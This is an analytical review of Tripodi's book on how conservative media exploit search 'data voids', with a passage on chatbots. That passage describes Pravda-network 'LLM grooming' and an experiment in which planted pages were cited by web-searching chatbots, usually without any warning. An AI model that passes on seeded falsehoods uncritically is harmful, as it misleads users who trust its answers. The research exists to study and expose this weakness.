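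Google had a warning banner for searches that might return unreliable information, but it appeared on only about 0.02% of the queries in the first two rounds and had disappeared by September 2024. Because the results had hardly improved, Robertson and colleagues suspect that Google dropped the banner. They also found that it never appeared when a query restricted the search to particular sites, so someone could share a link to a search for "covid vaccine detox" on a single unreliable health site, and people who clicked on it would see no warning.

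These queries are close to Tripodi's subject because people had shared them to get others to search. About one in a hundred led to poor results, a small share that could still amount to many searches. But the method would probably miss a case like Ohr's, because it measures how reliable sites are without checking whether they all take the same side. Some of the posts also dated back to 2006, so voids that opened during breaking news could have closed long before the team ran the searches.

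Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *SWARM*, assessed search results by what each page said rather than by the reputation of its site. They used results that Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the Russian search engine Yandex returned in January 2024 for queries in nine languages about 20 pro-Kremlin narratives. Trained readers judged that 18% of the 2,183 pages supported the narrative in question, ranging from 8% of Hindi pages to 36% of Russian-language pages. A list of known propaganda sites missed most of the supporting pages, because many were on mainstream sites.

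Tonneau and colleagues show that searchers can find propaganda on well-covered subjects, such as sanctions against Russia, and that studies that score whole sites will undercount it. The 18% is not a rate of data voids, because such subjects have plenty of reporting and about half the pages came from queries that already stated the narrative as fact.

### Data voids in chatbots

Chatbots that search the web can run into the same gaps. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that leading chatbots had repeated false claims from the Pravda network in 33% of their answers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes the network as a group of 150 sites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. NewsGuard suspected "LLM grooming", which means flooding the web with falsehoods so that chatbots absorb them in training or find them when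 they search.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested the other explanation, that chatbots cite such sites when they can find little else. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions in Britain and Switzerland, repeating them to get 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, and 8% (34 answers) cited a Pravda site. Most of those 34 cast doubt on the claim. All of them came from narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervised 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia, rather than broad ones, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine.

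This is good evidence that obscure questions are riskier, but the study's design made that result likely. Alyukov and colleagues wrote several of the narrow questions to match claims that appeared only in Pravda stories, and they asked only three broad ones. Nearly all the citations came from Copilot, while ChatGPT and Gemini never cited Pravda, so the choice of chatbot also mattered.

Voids and deliberate seeding can also work together, since someone has to publish the page that fills the void. Alyukov and colleagues concede that a campaign could target particular voids, but they doubt that Pravda does, because it republishes pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. Still, a network that republishes so broadly will fill some voids without aiming at them. An article in Lawfare argues that some chatbot errors are accidental and others result from direct attempts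 to corrupt the systems. That seems more plausible than a single explanation for all the errors.

In October 2025, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, tested how chatbots surface Russian state media. According to Riddle, a site on Russian affairs, the institute's researchers also blamed information voids. But questions about NATO and peace talks led to pro-Kremlin sources far more often than questions about Ukrainian refugees did. NATO and the peace talks are widely covered, so a lack of coverage can't be the whole explanation.

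Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, created their own data voids by inventing 56 harmless claims and publishing one page about each. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the claims. The planted page turned up in 31% of the 504 answers, usually as a citation. Pages about claims tied to recent news events appeared most often, as the Sutherland Springs case would suggest, and pages about conspiracy theories appeared least often. Only about 27% of the answers that used or cited a planted page included a warning or expressed doubt. Asking a skeptical question made a warning more likely but did not reliably keep the page out of the answer.

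The experiment also bears on Tripodi's claims about SEO. Features meant to make a page more attractive to chatbots had no detectable effect, but the visibility of its host site had a very large effect. Pages on the least visible sites never appeared in an answer. If search engines work similarly, the established outlets that wrote about Ohr had an advantage that a newcomer could not gain through clever tagging.

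Guerra and colleagues then added two phrases from each planted page to the questions. The pages' success rate rose from 29% to 39% in ChatGPT, from 32% to 39% in Gemini, and from 32% to 38% in Sonar Pro. The increases are modest, but they fit the pattern of the Northam searches.

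## Reviews, the question of intent and the book's place in disinformation research

*The Propagandists' Playbook* has had few full reviews, and those by Lanuza and Lesage are both favorable. Reviews by conservatives are hard to find, so the people Tripodi accuses seem to have left her account mostly unanswered. The closest thing to a debate took place before the book came out, when the website MercatorNet ran an essay by the psychologist Robert Epstein arguing that Google is politically biased. The next day it published Tripodi's *Conservatives have no reason to gripe about Google*. Both essays were about Google's conduct, so her claims about conservative media were not tested.

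### Reviews

Lanuza credits the book with three contributions. Tripodi includes the churches and community groups that send people to their search engines, and she explains polarization by looking at how people decide what to trust. The third contribution, which Lanuza considers the most important, is the idea that conservative elites deny their audiences alternative information as well as spreading disinformation, though Lanuza acknowledges that Tripodi never argues this explicitly. The idea goes beyond the evidence, because some of Tripodi's interviewees regularly followed CNN or liberal podcasts, and Robertson and colleagues found that Google showed strong Republicans and strong Democrats fairly similar news.

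Lanuza's main objection is that Tripodi doesn't make clear who the conservative elites are. They might be only billionaires, or rich propagandists too, and readers can't tell whether they invent stories or amplify other people's. Lanuza thinks this doesn't diminish the book's overall value, but it is a serious problem for a charge of manipulation, which depends on what particular people knew. In the Nellie Ohr case, writers at small sites, editors at Fox News and Devin Nunes all played different parts, and evidence that one of them understood search engines wouldn't show that the others did.

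Lanuza also believes that Tripodi's observations apply to many conservative and nationalist movements outside the United States. This is plausible for data voids, which can occur in any language, but less so for scriptural inference, because Tripodi traces that habit to American Protestantism.

Lesage had studied the religious right herself in the 1990s. Her material included training tapes from the Christian Coalition, which the broadcaster Pat Robertson and the organizer Ralph Reed built into a network of local Republican activists. On one tape, Rebecca Hagelin, a media director for conservative organizations, taught chapters to rehearse together until they had a memorable phrase for each important issue, and to prepare even their spontaneous comments this way. In the same period, Paul Weyrich, a founder of the Heritage Foundation, ran a television network that sent congressional staffers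 a daily summary of news and talking points.

The tapes are good evidence that conservative organizers coined phrases on purpose. But they predate Google, and rehearsing a slogan is an ordinary part of politics. Lesage, who places herself on the left, thinks the right was better at this because it had more money and coordination, while the left distrusted institutions and authority. She bases this on long experience of both movements and doesn't measure the difference.

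### Earlier research on propaganda and search

Tripodi's idea of a right-wing information ecosystem builds on *Network Propaganda* (2018), by Yochai Benkler, Robert Faris and Hal Roberts. They mapped links and shares among millions of news stories and found that the American media system was asymmetric. Outlets on the right formed a separate cluster around Fox News and Breitbart, where false stories spread with little correction, while outlets on the left remained connected to mainstream newsrooms, which more often caught each other's mistakes.

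Tripodi includes offline groups, such as Bible studies and phone banks, that a map of links between websites leaves out. She also studies the people doing the searching, whereas a map of links can't explain why a reader goes from one page to the next. Her approach is somewhat less precise, because the conversations that lead someone to Google are harder to count than links.

Safiya Umoja Noble had already argued in *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018) that search engines are not neutral. Her best-known example was a search for "black girls" that returned pornography, which she blamed on racism and sexism in society and on Google's commercial interests. Tripodi agrees that no search is neutral, and she mentioned the same finding, without naming Noble, in a 2024 talk to librarians published as *Data Voids and Echo Chambers* (Tripodi and Moeller, 2025). Noble concentrated on what a search company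 does with an ordinary query, while Tripodi pays more attention to the people who get others to type a particular phrase.

Alice Marwick's sociotechnical model of media effects, also from 2018, explains the spread of false news by considering the people involved, the message and the technology together. It fits Tripodi's objection to the "duped voter" because it treats audiences as people who interpret what they read. Tripodi later applied the model with Marwick and the sociologist Lauren Garcia in *‘Do your own research’* (2023). The article also cites Herta Herzog's research on the 1938 radio broadcast of *The War of the Worlds*, which found that most listeners had responded by looking into the story.

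The conservative network and the habit of checking were already known. The book adds an account of how the two work together, in which politicians and broadcasters prepare the results that people find when they check.

### Intent

Tripodi has usually described this preparation as deliberate. In July 2019, she told senators that conservative media organizations understand search. The announcement of her February 2023 talk at Harvard describes propagandists as "seeding the internet beforehand" and then encouraging people to do their own research. She told Salon that propagandists had borrowed the technique from advertising, where a company invents a product name so that searches won't lead to a more established rival.

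One of her examples is "stop the steal", the slogan of Trump supporters who claimed that Democrats had stolen the 2020 election. Tripodi told the librarians that searches for the phrase rose slightly before the 2016 election and again around the 2018 elections. They peaked before the 2020 election and rose again just before January 6, 2021. In the days before the attack on the Capitol, Google completed "stop the" with "steal rally". Tripodi concludes that the people behind the slogan had effectively tricked the search engine.

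The dates show that the slogan was available years before Trump lost. They are weaker evidence of manipulation, because Google bases its suggestions largely on what other people search for. Thousands of people were looking for the rally, and their searches alone could have produced the suggestion.

Tripodi, Garcia and Marwick are more cautious in their 2023 article. They write that their data "cannot prove whether the originator of the claims fully understood" the technology. They consider intent nearly impossible to prove and think focusing on it distracts from the effects of false claims. They submitted the article in October 2022, two months after the book came out, so Tripodi held both positions at about the same time.

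They propose studying "affordance activation" instead. An affordance is something a technology lets people do, such as turning a word into a link by putting a hashtag in front of it. Someone activates it by making a claim that leads others to try the feature and treat the result as proof.

### The "#1984" case

Twitter banned Trump on January 8, 2021. The next day, a co-founder of the conservative site *The Federalist* tweeted that Twitter would not let people use "1984" as a hashtag, the title of George Orwell's novel about a state that watches and censors its citizens. Followers tried it, found that "#1984" did not become a link, and posted about it. "1984" began trending, and people who clicked on the topic saw the original tweet and more failed attempts.

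Twitter did not allow any hashtag made only of numbers, so "#2021" and "#123" would have failed too. Someone eventually explained this and showed that "#NineteenEightyFour" worked. That reply received just over 1,000 likes, while the original tweet received 20,000 likes and 12,000 retweets.

People who tried the hashtag were right that it didn't work, but they didn't try another number, which would have ruled out censorship of Orwell. The case clearly shows how checking a claim can mislead people even if nobody lies, as the co-founder may not have known the rule either. But the likes and retweets don't show whether the test changed anyone's mind, and many of these followers probably already believed that Twitter censored conservatives.

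Academics with no sympathy for a claim can also help spread it. *The Occidental Quarterly*, a white supremacist magazine, appears in Google Scholar alongside peer-reviewed journals, partly because Google's software indexes almost any PDF laid out like a paper. Tripodi, Garcia and Marwick found antiracist papers that cited one of the magazine's articles, in which Richard Lynn argues that a "pigmentocracy", a society ranked by skin color, is good. The researchers believe that scholars cited the article for the concept without reading it properly, and that these citations made it look more legitimate and helped its ranking.

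A QAnon campaign from the summer of 2020 looks more like deliberate deception. Followers of the conspiracy theory claimed that the furniture company Wayfair was trafficking children. They told skeptics to enter a product number and a short code into Yandex, which returned disturbing pictures of children. Any number would have produced such pictures, because the code matched the name of a Russian image site that Google and Bing block. A member of a Reddit support group for friends and families of QAnon followers called the method "100% a trick". Whoever devised it may have meant to deceive, but many of the people who passed it on may have been sincere.

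### The argument without intent

Most of what Tripodi says about searchers does not depend on anyone's intent, because one-sided or unreliable results can mislead people even if nobody planned them.

The accusation that the suppliers set a trap does depend on intent. Lanuza describes the propaganda in the book as deliberate and systematic. Without intent, the seven steps describe how like-minded politicians, outlets and voters end up confirming one another's stories. This would still be a useful finding, but it is closer to what Benkler, Faris and Roberts had already reported. It would also attribute the difference between left and right to how their media are organized, without implying that one side is less honest.

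Tripodi, Garcia and Marwick still partly make the accusation. They write that Ben Shapiro, Joe Rogan and Dan Bongino followed the playbook when they recommended the search engine DuckDuckGo, by "seeding the internet with problematic content" and tagging it with curated keywords. They do not show that any of the three men knew how search rankings work.

They may also be too pessimistic about proving intent. Emails between editors or instructions to an SEO consultant could show that an outlet planned to capture a phrase, just as the Christian Coalition tapes show that Hagelin taught people to prepare their own phrases. Tripodi's interviews with voters and her counts of video tags don't provide that kind of evidence.

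### Tripodi's remedy

Tripodi's advice is mainly for searchers. She told Salon that people should not expect technology companies to fix the problem, and that they should think critically about their keywords and spend more time judging the quality of their sources, because "Google is not a helpful librarian". She also worried that readers would respond by leaving Google, even though any search engine would give them largely the same information for the same keywords.

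Her article with Garcia and Marwick casts doubt on that last point. It cites a New York Times test in which DuckDuckGo was more likely than Google to amplify inaccurate information. The Wayfair search also depended on Yandex showing pages that most other search engines block. Changing search engines can therefore make the results worse, and it will not correct a slanted query.

In her talk, Tripodi suggested simple ways for librarians to teach how keywords affect search results. Children can search for "dogs are the best" and then "cats are the best", and find good arguments for both. For adults, she compared two searches about voting in Washington State. "Noncitizen voting rights Washington State" returned official state and county pages, while an almost twenty-year-old newspaper article dominated the results for "illegal alien voter fraud Spokane WA". She acknowledged that this was not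 a scientific test.

Lesage proposes similar exercises for students, such as inventing keywords for a fictional product or finding pages they disagree with and analyzing the language.

These exercises teach people to recognize a slanted phrase. They are less helpful with neutral-looking terms like Nellie Ohr's name or the $1.4 million in the Northam advertisement. People new to a subject may not know what else to search for. Even a balanced query made only a modest difference in Leung and Urminsky's caffeine study.

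Tripodi's research on abortion searches shows a further limit. She and Aashka Dave visited five libraries in North Carolina and asked 52 people to imagine that a friend with an unexpected pregnancy was considering ending it. The participants said what they thought and then searched on a laptop with no personal profile. A little over half would have supported the friend's decision, and almost all of these supporters searched for "Planned Parenthood", "abortion near me", or "abortion" with the name of the state. The other participants used more varied queries, including searches for adoption and counseling.

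The study supports Tripodi's view that beliefs influence queries. But "abortion near me" is a straightforward request for a service, and many of the top results were crisis pregnancy centers, which do not provide abortions and try to dissuade people from having them. Journalists had found that Google sold these centers millions of dollars' worth of advertising. Searchers could not have worked out which results were clinics by thinking harder about the keyword, but Google could have labelled or ranked the results differently.

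Google has made some changes of this kind. At a May 2024 panel organized by New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP), Google's Zoe Darmé said that its systems favor higher-quality pages on sensitive topics such as health. CSMaP's *Event Recap* (2024) adds that Google has built features for learning more about a result. But Google's warning banner for unreliable results had disappeared by September 2024, which gives Tripodi some reason to doubt that companies will solve the problem.

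Tripodi is also working on a remedy that relies less on individual searchers. In the talk, she described a project with other scholars to find out whether contested phrases and vandalism on Wikipedia can reveal data voids as they form. She wants to turn this into a dashboard for librarians, journalists and technologists, so that reliable pages can fill a void early. This could help where careful searching cannot, but someone would still have to publish quickly enough, and search engines would have to rank the new page highly.

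### AI-written answers

Tripodi's comments on AI-written search answers are brief and date from 2024, although the text of her talk came out in July 2025. At the CSMaP panel, she called data voids "particularly problematic" in AI search because a conversational answer seems more trustworthy. In the talk, she described an AI answer that recommended eating one small rock a day, citing geologists. She was also concerned about gaps in Wikipedia, where she had found that editors disproportionately nominate articles about women for deletion. She connected this to ChatGPT, which she said names mostly men when asked for notable scientists.

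Later tests give mixed support to her concern about accuracy. NPR and NewsGuard asked chatbots and search engines about false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than the search engines, but that the AI summaries above search results fared worse. Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam, in *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, also found problems with such summaries. Testing whether people trust a false answer more because it sounds conversational would require a different study, one that compares readers' reactions to the same claim in different formats.
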